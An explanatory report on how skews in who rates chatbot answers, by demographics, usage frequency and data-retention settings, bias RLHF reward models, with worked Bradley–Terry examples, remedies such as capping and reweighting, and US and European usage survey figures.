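# Who Gives Feedback to Language Models: Demographic and Usage Skews and Their Effect on Reward Models

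## How a user's feedback becomes part of a reward model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in large amounts of writing. Developers train these models further on human judgements of their answers, because prediction alone does not make them follow instructions well. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, called a reward model, learns from these judgements to score how good a response is. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

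Those judgements come from paid raters, other AI systems, and the people who use the product. Users' judgements are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they come from an unrepresentative subset of users, who are themselves unrepresentative of the public. Some groups adopt chatbots sooner, talk to them more, rate more answers, or more often let a company keep their data. A reward model trained on this data may therefore reflect some people's preferences more than others'.

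### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose. For example, a user might ask for a recipe, notice that the answer leaves out the oven temperature, and press the thumbs-down button. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recorded that in May 2023 ChatGPT offered thumbs up or down, a box for a written comment, and, after a user regenerated an answer, a question about whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Some products also show two answers side by side and ask the user to choose.

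Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from what the user says or does next. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give the example of a user who gets a chart and replies, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The user hasn't rated the chart, but the reply implies that it fell short. Besides praise, Liu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of negative reply: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something missing. Developers can also infer feedback from actions, such as the clicks, copies and skips used by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*.

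Users give implicit feedback far more often than explicit feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users attach a heart to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. They call these hearts implicit signals, but the hearts are explicit by the definition above because a user has to press and hold to leave one. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the opening request in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those turns. That probably overstates the rate in ordinary traffic, because about two thirds of the conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already marked feedback. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a company wanting a lot of data has good reason to look at replies as well as buttons.

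One rating, one choice or one inferred judgement makes one feedback event. A single person can produce hundreds.

### From a judgement to a training pair

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard procedure, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The developer splits each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so a contractor who ranks A above B and B above C produces three pairs. The ranking stage used about 33,000 prompts.

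Most of the prompts came from customers trying the models in OpenAI's web interface, and each user ID could contribute at most 200. So customers largely chose the topics, and contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to broader human values. When a company trains on its users' own ratings, the same self-selected people choose the topics and judge the answers.

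User feedback rarely compares two answers, because a thumbs up or down rates only one. If several answers to the same prompt have ratings, a developer can pair a high-rated one with a low-rated one. Han and colleagues used individual responses instead. They took a million responses from live traffic, labelled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and trained a classifier to predict the label. Because hearts are so scarce, they raised the share of hearted responses in the training examples to 10%. They used the predicted probability of a heart as the reward.

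A developer must first find the complaints that users make in conversation. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted over 170,000 feedback samples from chats. A stronger model can then rewrite the faulted answer to address the complaint, which gives a worse and a better response to the same request. Liu and colleagues generated rewritten answers this way as training material. Detecting feedback is error-prone. When they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label whole conversations, it caught about 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and about 61% of the turns it flagged did contain feedback. If detection misses some kinds of complaint more often than others, such as indirect or very polite ones, then extraction drops some people's judgements before training begins.

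Silence is harder still. Han and colleagues' zeros cover answers that users disliked and answers that users liked without bothering to react. Wang and colleagues put the problem in an equation:

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user truly likes the answer and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that opinion, for instance by copying a good answer, and 0 if not. The company records a copy, Y, only when both are 1. People copy good factual answers into documents but almost never copy good small talk, so a model that treats every uncopied answer as bad will undervalue small talk. Wang and colleagues estimate how likely each prompt and response was to lead to any action at all, and correct for that. They tested this on existing preference data after artificially hiding some of the judgements. The estimate depends only on the prompt and response, so it can correct for answers that attract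 little feedback but not for users who give little.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models that learn from pairs use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A reward model gives two responses to the same prompt, A and B, the scores r(A) and r(B). The predicted probability that a judge picks A is P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

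Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit known human choices. For each pair of responses, the developer computes the loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the reward model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one and small when it does the opposite. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

That average counts each pair once, so someone who contributed fifty pairs carries fifty times the weight of someone who contributed one, unless the developer caps or reweights contributions. The standard method is therefore event-weighted rather than person-weighted (each person counts once). *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) formally states the assumption that usually obscures this. It treats each data point as beginning with a user sampled from a population, whose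 preferences the finished language model then reflects. With live feedback, users select themselves. Where groups disagree, the learned score shifts toward the over-represented group's preferences, an error known as aggregation bias.

In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in InstructGPT) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its starting version. They can also combine several reward models. Han and colleagues gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness model and 0.3 to a safety model, both built on paid annotators' judgements, and between 0 and 0.3 to a model built on users' heart reactions.

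### Where people drop out

Before a person's opinion can reach any of this machinery, that person has to adopt a chatbot, use it, give feedback, and have the data kept for training. Each stage thins out some groups more than others. For any group:

share of feedback ∝ population share × adoption rate × conversations per user × feedback rate × share of data retained

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual shares, work out the product for every group and divide each by the total.

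As an illustration, the table uses made-up numbers for an imaginary town of 1,000 people, 400 in Group A and 600 in Group B.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Chatbot users (1 in 2 of A, 1 in 3 of B) | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Conversations in a month (20 and 10 per user) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| Feedback events (2 and 1 per 100 conversations) | 80 | 20 | 80% |
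| Events kept for training (50% and 75%) | 40 | 15 | 73% |

No single gap is larger than a factor of two, yet the average member of Group A ends up with four times the weight of the average member of Group B. The retention stage lowers Group A's share from 80% to 73%, because in this town Group A guards its privacy more. A survey of adoption alone, the stage with the most easily available data, would have put that share at 50%.

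Each rate must use the same unit as the count it multiplies. The feedback rate must be per conversation, since an average over users would give the wrong total if the most active users also rate most often. The retention rate must be the share of feedback events kept, not the share of accounts that permit training. Group totals also don't show how concentrated the feedback is, since five people might have produced all 80 of Group A's events.

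### Whose conversations companies may keep

The companies' own rules in the second half of 2026 partly explain the last stage. Whether they train on chats from personal accounts depends largely on settings. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and its *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google can train its models on chats when the Keep activity setting is on, and human reviewers read a subset of them. When the setting is off, Google does not train on future chats unless the user sends feedback. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user has allowed it, and may also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, according to its *Is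 my data used for model training?*. All three companies exclude temporary or incognito chats from ordinary model training.

Defaults matter because many people never open a settings page. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six developers' policies and found that all six trained on users' chats. It reports that Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they explicitly opted in until September 2025, when it began training on them unless they opted out. Microsoft offered a way to opt out, and Meta offered no clear one.

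Work accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu conversations, or on data sent through its API (which lets other software use its models), unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out a similar rule for its commercial products, on a separate page from the consumer one of the same title. Google warns work and school account holders that different terms may apply. The conversations available for training are therefore skewed towards personal accounts, and someone who uses a chatbot only through an employer's plan may contribute nothing.

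Ratings are an exception to these rules. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This applies to commercial customers too, although the owner of a team or enterprise plan can turn off the rating buttons. If a user has turned off Google's Keep activity setting and then sends feedback, Google also receives their last 24 hours of chats.

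The retention factor in the product formula therefore differs between the two kinds of feedback. An opt-out removes almost all of a person's implicit feedback but leaves their explicit feedback in place, so the opted-out users who remain in the data are mostly those who rate responses. Anthropic also removes the user ID from feedback before using it, which protects the user. But without some other marker, fifty ratings from one account would look the same as ratings from fifty people, so nobody could weight them by person afterwards.

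A policy saying that a company "may" train on feedback does not show that it does. Lambert notes that some products collect ratings only to compare models. In at least one documented case, reported by Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on non-factual answers, together with additional labelled comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4. But Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that developers also use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the judgements. He says the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Han and colleagues are an exception in having published their weights, but those weights come from experimental runs. The product formula can be used to estimate who supplied the user feedback, but how much that feedback affects the finished reward model depends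 on a mix of data that companies mostly do not disclose.

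## When an unrepresentative group of raters changes what the model learns

A skew in who gives feedback distorts the reward model only when the overrepresented raters prefer different answers from everyone else. If everyone prefers the same answer, it makes no difference who gives the feedback.

### The error formula

Take one prompt and two answers, A and B. Group g makes up a share π_g of the people, supplies a share w_g of the feedback events, and prefers A with probability p_g. The reward model receives the prompt and the answers but not the rater's identity, so it can make only one prediction, q, of the chance that a judge picks A. Averaged over all events, the training loss is

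L(q) = −P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q), where P = Σ w_g p_g

P is the fraction of events in which A won. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives q = P, so the loss is smallest when the model predicts the event-weighted average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive the same result and call it an implicit averaging over groups. A survey that asked each person once would have found Σ π_g p_g instead. The error is the difference:

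error = Σ (w_g − π_g) p_g

With two groups, w₂ = 1 − w₁ and π₂ = 1 − π₁, and the formula reduces to

error = (w₁ − π₁)(p₁ − p₂)

The error is zero if each group's share of the feedback matches its share of the people, or if the groups agree. With more groups, the error equals the covariance, across people, between how often someone rates (relative to the average person) and how likely that person is to prefer A. A few people can therefore supply most of the feedback without changing the score, as long as how often people rate is uncorrelated with how likely they are to prefer A.

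*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averages one of its measures over pairs and, separately, over annotators. The second average gives prolific annotators no more weight than others. The two averages differ by less than one point in every category, so the prolific annotators were not unusual, at least on that measure.

Weighting people equally doesn't remove a bias that all raters share, such as a preference for long answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It splits each annotator's bias into a part common to all annotators and a personal deviation. The common part depends only on the prompt and the response, so the learned reward can include all of it. The reward cannot represent the personal deviations, because the annotator's identity is not an input to the model.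 These deviations sum to zero when each annotator counts once, but they may not cancel in the training data if some annotators contribute far more than others.

### A worked example

Suppose a service has 1,000 users. A hundred heavy users each rate 27 answers a month and the other 900 users each rate two, so a heavy user rates 13.5 times as often. All the ratings concern the same choice between A and B.

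| | Heavy users | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Feedback events | 2,700 | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| Probability of preferring A | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
| Events in which A wins | 2,160 | 720 | 2,880 |

Counting each person once gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44, so B wins. Counting each event once gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, so A wins. The formula gives the same gap, (0.6 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.20.

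Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts these probabilities into reward differences: r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)). The difference is log(0.44 / 0.56) = −0.24 when weighted by person and log(0.64 / 0.36) = +0.58 when weighted by event. The skew raises A's reward by about 0.82 relative to B's and reverses their order.

The last stage of training can make this much worse. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers with almost equal support. If nothing keeps the language model close to its starting version, it learns to give the higher-scoring answer every time, so a tiny change in the groups' shares can switch it from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

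The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the jump less abrupt. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means a stronger penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025). If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the person-weighted rewards would lead it to give A about 8% of the time, and the event-weighted rewards over 99%.

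A developer can limit heavy users' influence by capping how many ratings each person contributes. With a cap of six, three times the others' rate, heavy users supply 600 of 2,400 ratings, or 25%. A's share of the preferences is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so A and B tie with a reward difference of zero. The choice of cap decides the outcome here, since a looser cap leaves A ahead and a tighter one puts B ahead. The cap of six also discards 2,100 of the 4,500 ratings.

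The alternative is to keep every event and weight it by π_g / w_g, which is 1/6 for heavy users and 2.25 for the rest. This restores 0.44 exactly, but uneven weights make the estimate noisier. By the usual formula from survey statistics, the 4,500 weighted events carry about as much information as 2,200 equally weighted ones.

Both remedies need some record of which ratings came from the same person, and neither brings in people who never rate. A cap can make users count more equally, but groups that rarely use chatbots will still be under-represented. Survey researchers deal with this by post-stratification, which reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

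*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) replicates labels on tweets so that the pool of annotators more closely matches the population. Models that predict offensive language performed worse when trained on labels from an unrepresentative pool, and replication made their predicted probabilities more accurate without new labels. The benefit was harder to judge for hate speech, which was rare in the data. These models were classifiers rather than reward models, but replication reweights the training data in the same way for both. It also assumes that the few members of a group who give labels resemble the rest of the group.

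### When groups ask about different things

The worked example has everyone rating the same pair. In real use, people choose their own prompts, and a reward model does receive the prompt. The shares that matter are therefore the shares on each prompt x:

P(x) = Σ w_g(x) p_g(x)

Suppose programmers supply 90% of all feedback, nearly all of it on code, and novelists supply nearly all of the small amount on dialogue. The programmers then don't outvote the novelists on dialogue prompts, but the scarcity of dialogue feedback produces a coverage gap (poor accuracy where there are few judgements) more than aggregation bias. If only 44% of novelists prefer answer A and there are just 25 judgements, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that most of them favour A.

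Ten times as much feedback from the same novelists would make the score for dialogue far more reliable, but collecting that much more from the 1,000 users in the worked example would only estimate the same 0.64 more precisely.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Those aims conflict when someone asks for help with a crime. But most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while people had written most prompts in the harmlessness part to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on both parts therefore learned to apply the standard that matched the prompt. To create a real conflict, the researchers used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

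After that change, the combined model could no longer distinguish judgements by the standard they followed. The researchers tested it on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness judgements and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness judgements.

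Aggregation bias is therefore most likely where groups ask the same thing in the same way. The model can infer something about who is asking from a prompt in Spanish, but very little from "explain inflation". The two problems can also occur together. If programmers like bullet points and few people have rated dialogue, a reward model may also favor bullet points in dialogue, where novelists would object to them.

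### With three or more answers

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one preferred in most comparisons, but with three or more, it can rank an answer above another that most comparisons favor. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ in ways the model cannot observe, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen answer from the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

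Their example has three answers, here called X, Y and Z:

| Share of judgements | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 60% | X, Y, Z |
| 30% | Y, Z, X |
| 10% | Z, Y, X |

X beats Y by 60 to 40 and beats Z by 60 to 40, while Y beats Z by 90 to 10. Counting a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the Borda counts are:

- X: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- Y: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- Z: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33

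Answer Y gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer X to both Y and Z. The reward model gives each answer a single score. Y beats Z by a large margin, which requires a large gap between their scores, while X beats Z by a small margin, which requires a small gap. No set of scores can match both margins and also put X above Y, so training produces a compromise in which Y scores highest.

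A skew in the feedback can also change this result. If the first group's share rises from 60% to 64% and the second group's falls by the same amount, X overtakes Y. X would have won a simple vote in both cases because the first group was already a majority.

The outcome also depends on which answers people get to compare. If the developer leaves Z out of the comparisons, X wins. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher. Neither group likes the third answer best, and unlimited data would not remove the effect. With live feedback, the answers users see depend largely on what the language model tends to produce, so those tendencies can affect the ranking too.

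The comparison with elections has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of this literature, repeats Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. Borda's theorem describes the target of training, but a real reward model trained on patchy data may differ noticeably from that target.

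### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that no single reward model can serve groups that disagree. They prove a lower bound on the distance between the reward that a single model learns and the reward that fits group u:

distance ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

Here η_u is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each response. The guaranteed fit gets worse as the group gets smaller and its preferences get more distinctive.

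The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and varied how many came from each. With equal numbers, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second two to one, that accuracy fell to 49%, about chance, and at ten to one it fell to 42%. Accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%. Simulated annotators probably follow their assigned preferences more consistently than people do, so accuracy may fall less with real groups.

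Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages. The first sorts users into groups without knowing anything about them except their choices:

1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each user to whichever model best predicts that user's choices.
3. Retrain each model on the choices of the users assigned to it.
4. Repeat until the assignments settle.

In the second stage, the developer trains one language model against all of these reward models. At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward is lowest and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. In a small test with simulated groups, GPT-4 rated the resulting model above the untrained one 57.5% of the time when judging by the first group's preferences and 60% of the time when judging by the second group's. When the language model was instead trained with a single reward model on feedback skewed ten to one, the corresponding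 figures were 55% and 45%.

Another test used film reviews, with 80% of the feedback favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This is an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, and neither group had a preference about the quality the other wanted. When two groups want opposite things, as in the worked example, the method can at best produce a compromise.

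Shirali and colleagues object that the groups' reward scores have no fixed zero point. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged but make that group look ten points better off, so the algorithm would prioritize the other groups. They prove, under mild conditions, that only a weighted average of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such arbitrary choices. A developer can avoid this problem by setting a common zero point, such as each group's satisfaction with the starting model, but that choice then affects which group counts as worst off.

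In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a related task, choosing which finished models to recommend. They avoid the problem by using win rates, which have a natural scale, and look for a mix of models whose lowest win rate in any group is as high as possible.

Kim and colleagues propose proportionality instead. If 56% of people prefer B, the model would ideally give B about 56% of the time rather than always. Their method estimates the range of possible group shares from the comparisons alone, without labels for the groups. But these are shares of the feedback, so if heavy users are 10% of the people and supply 60% of the feedback, the method cannot recover the 10% figure.

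### Who should count

Using the word "error" in the formula assumes that each person should count equally. Shirali and colleagues defend this as the natural default because any unequal weighting needs a strong justification. That default doesn't settle which people to include. A company might count its users or the whole public, including people who have never used a chatbot but are affected by the decisions of people who have.

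There is a serious case for giving frequent users' feedback more weight. They read more of the answers, so their preferences should count for more if the aim is to make the average conversation go well. They may also be better judges, because they have seen more ways for an answer to fail. A strict cap on each user's feedback would also discard useful information.

But this is a reason to weight people by how much they use the product, and the number of feedback events also depends on how readily they press the rating buttons. Suppose the heavy users in the worked example have five times as many conversations as the others but still rate 13.5 times as often. Weighting by conversations would give them 36% of the total weight and reduce support for A from 0.64, the figure from raw events, to 0.54. A would still win, but by a much smaller margin. The rest of its lead under raw events comes from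 heavy users' greater readiness to rate, which is hard to defend as a reason to count someone more.

How much people use a product also depends partly on how well it already suits them. Someone who finds a chatbot's answers patronising may stop using it, and a company that weights feedback by use will then give less weight to that person's views and more to those of people who liked the tone. Over several rounds of training, the product could increasingly suit the people who already like it. Heavy users don't necessarily have good judgement either, since a person can ask for medical advice every day without learning which answers were wrong.

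Feedback could instead be weighted by how much each user has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive a poorer student of the chance to go to college. Counting each user once wouldn't help, because most users really are well-off, and counting the whole public might not help either.

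Choices between two answers don't show how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In the first, half the people gain three points from answer B and the other half lose one. In the second, half gain one and the other half lose three. Both populations split 50–50 between B and its rival, yet B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. A developer who wants to account for how much people gain or lose needs other evidence, such as what happened to them after they took the advice. Asking people how strongly they feel would reward exaggeration, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

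Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgement, each of which calls for different raters. If it extends the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to consider, the rater only has to think as they would. If it serves as evidence, the right rater is someone who knows the subject or, when the question is what a community finds offensive, a representative sample of that community. If it carries authority because the raters stand in for the public, they must be a random or representative group. Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. Ratings should serve as evidence on the dose of a medicine and carry authority on whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, while whether it should sound excited is largely the designers' own choice.

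Frequent users have the strongest claim to a larger say on style and convenience, because they live with the result more than anyone else and a bad choice does little harm to others. On factual questions, a rater's influence should depend on whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which a company can test directly instead of inferring it from how often they log in. Frequent use gives no one a claim to a larger say on contested political questions.

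## Surveys of who uses chatbots and how often

Surveys can estimate how many people in each group use chatbots and how often they use them, which are two factors in the product formula. The Pew Research Center ran the most detailed recent survey of the United States, questioning 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Its report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), reports that 49% of US adults use a chatbot and 24% use one every day.

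Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, which makes the results much more trustworthy than a poll that anyone online can join. Of the panel members invited to this survey, 87% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who ignored the first letter, declined to join or dropped out later. Pew reweights the answers to match the population on age, education, race, frequency of internet use and several other traits. If people who join survey panels are unusually curious about new technology, this reweighting may not fully correct for that bias.

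### Gaps in adoption and in daily use

Pew asked all respondents whether they ever use a chatbot, then asked users how often. The daily figure combines the answers "about once a day", "several times a day", and "almost constantly". The age figures below come from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), and the figures for racial and ethnic groups come from *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The third column is the second divided by the first.

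| Group | Ever use | Use daily | Daily users as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 49% |
| Men | 50% | 27% | 54% |
| Women | 47% | 20% | 43% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| White | 46% | 20% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 26% | 53% |
| Black | 49% | 24% | 49% |
| Asian | 70% | 47% | 67% |

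Most of the gaps between groups are wider for daily use than for any use. Men are 1.06 times as likely as women to use a chatbot at all, but 1.35 times as likely to use one daily. If there are equal numbers of men and women, women make up about 48% of users and 43% of daily users. Adults aged 30–49 are about 2.7 times as likely as those 65 and over to use a chatbot, and about 4.9 times as likely to use one daily. In the younger group, 23% use one several times a day or more, compared with 4% of the older group, a ratio of nearly six.

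Sampling error doesn't explain the wider gaps in daily use. Within Pew's margins of error, the age ratio is roughly 2.4 to 3.0 for any use and 4 to 6 for daily use. The three-point difference in adoption between men and women could be chance, but the seven-point difference in daily use is too large to be.

The two youngest groups are an exception. Adults under 30 are slightly more likely than those aged 30–49 to use a chatbot, but slightly less likely to use one daily. Both differences are close to the margin of error, so it is safest to treat the two groups as about equal.

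In Pew's survey, Asian adults are 1.5 times as likely as White adults to use chatbots and more than 2.3 times as likely to use them daily. Their use remains higher after Pew accounts for gender, age, income and education. But Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, and its figures for Asian adults represent only English speakers. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much people use chatbots in Vietnamese or Tagalog, where a coverage gap is more likely than in English.

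### Which chatbot, and for what

A company trains on its own users' feedback, so the skew in that feedback depends on who uses its product. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of men and 44% of women use ChatGPT, while 9% of men and 4% of women use Claude. Men are also more likely to use Gemini (29% to 20%), Copilot (22% to 13%) and Grok (11% to 4%), while women are slightly more likely to use Meta AI (15% to 13%). On these figures, women would be half of ChatGPT's US users but about 31% of Claude's.

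The Claude estimate is much less certain. Pew asked half its sample, 2,555 people, about Claude, and only 6%, or about 150 people, said they used it. A ratio based on so few people could easily be off by a third, though men would still be a clear majority.

Groups also differ in what they use chatbots for. Among women, 11% use them for emotional support or advice, compared with 8% of men. The share is 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over. It is 7% for White adults, 13% for Hispanic adults, 15% for Black adults and 17% for Asian adults. More men than women use chatbots to search for information (45% compared with 39%). Feedback on emotional support answers may therefore come from a younger and more female group than feedback on search answers, even within one product. These figures are shares of people who ever use a chatbot for a given purpose, so they don't measure how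 many such conversations each group has.

### The gender gap since 2024

In August 2024, Pew found that 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026, the figures were 50% and 47%, which reduced the gap from 11 points to three. However, men were still 1.35 times as likely as women to use chatbots daily in 2026, close to the 2024 ratio of 1.39 for any use.

Pew changed the question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and it counted the rest as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so use may have risen more than the figures suggest. The 2024 filter may also have slightly exaggerated the gender gap if women were more likely than men to have used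 a chatbot without recognising the term. But to explain the whole change in the gap, the new wording would have to have shifted women's answers by eight points more than men's, which is unlikely.

International studies from before the latest Pew survey show a larger gap in adoption between men and women than that survey does. Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code) less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, reports that women's odds of using it were 22% lower across 12 of the studies. Odds are the share who use something divided by the share who don't. Pew's figures give odds for women that were 39% lower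 than men's in 2024 and 11% lower in 2026, but women's odds of daily use in 2026 were still 32% lower.

Otis and colleagues also estimated who visits the chatbots' websites. According to Jackson, women made up 42% of ChatGPT's users worldwide and 31% of Claude's. The Claude figure matches the share implied by Pew's survey, although the two cover different populations and years. The ChatGPT figure is well below the even split Pew found, perhaps because women in the United States have caught up faster than women elsewhere, or because web traffic measures something different from a survey question about whether people ever use ChatGPT.

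Otis and colleagues found that the gender gap remained when men and women had the same opportunity to try the technology, so unequal access does not fully explain it. Rules may also matter. *Are women missing out on AI* describes a Norwegian study in which bans on AI led to large gender gaps in use, presumably because men were more willing to ignore the bans.

Otis and colleagues warn of a cycle in which women use AI less, companies train on data that under-represents women's preferences, and the resulting systems suit women less well. The US figures don't support the prediction about adoption, since women took up chatbots faster than men after 2024. The cycle could still operate if women who find the answers unhelpful use chatbots only occasionally.

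European Commission figures also show a modest gender gap, with 35% of men and 30% of women using generative AI in 2025. Telegrafi's *Artificial Intelligence in the EU* reports that usage was higher among men in 21 EU countries and higher among women in Estonia, Slovenia, Lithuania and Croatia.

### Education, income, work and country

Use varies much more by education and age than by gender. In the same European statistics, 49% of people with a high level of formal education used generative AI, compared with 26% of those with a medium level and 22% of those with little or none. Use fell from 64% at ages 16–24 to 7% at ages 65–74. The education gap is probably wider among adults past school age, because the group with little education includes 16-year-olds still at school, who are in the age group that uses AI most.

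The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, found a similar pattern across its members, with gaps in use of 53.6 percentage points by age, about 21 points each by education and income, and 4.2 points by gender. ITIF (2026), a US think tank, cites the OECD's database in putting overall use at 36.8% of individuals in 2025.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Pew's 49%. Eurostat's *Individuals* dataset, for instance, counts people who used a generative AI tool in the last three months, while Pew asks whether people ever use a chatbot. It is safer to compare groups within one survey than to compare usage rates across surveys.

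According to Euronews (2026), the highest-income households use AI the most in 22 EU countries, but the lowest-income households do in Belgium and Slovakia. In Ireland, unusually, people with little education use it the most.

Gottfried and colleagues report that 41% of lower-income adults in the United States use chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. For a household of three, the lower tier covers incomes below about $51,900 and the upper tier incomes above about $155,600, adjusted for local living costs. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate (49% and 50%), so differences in adoption alone would not give either party's supporters a larger share of the feedback.

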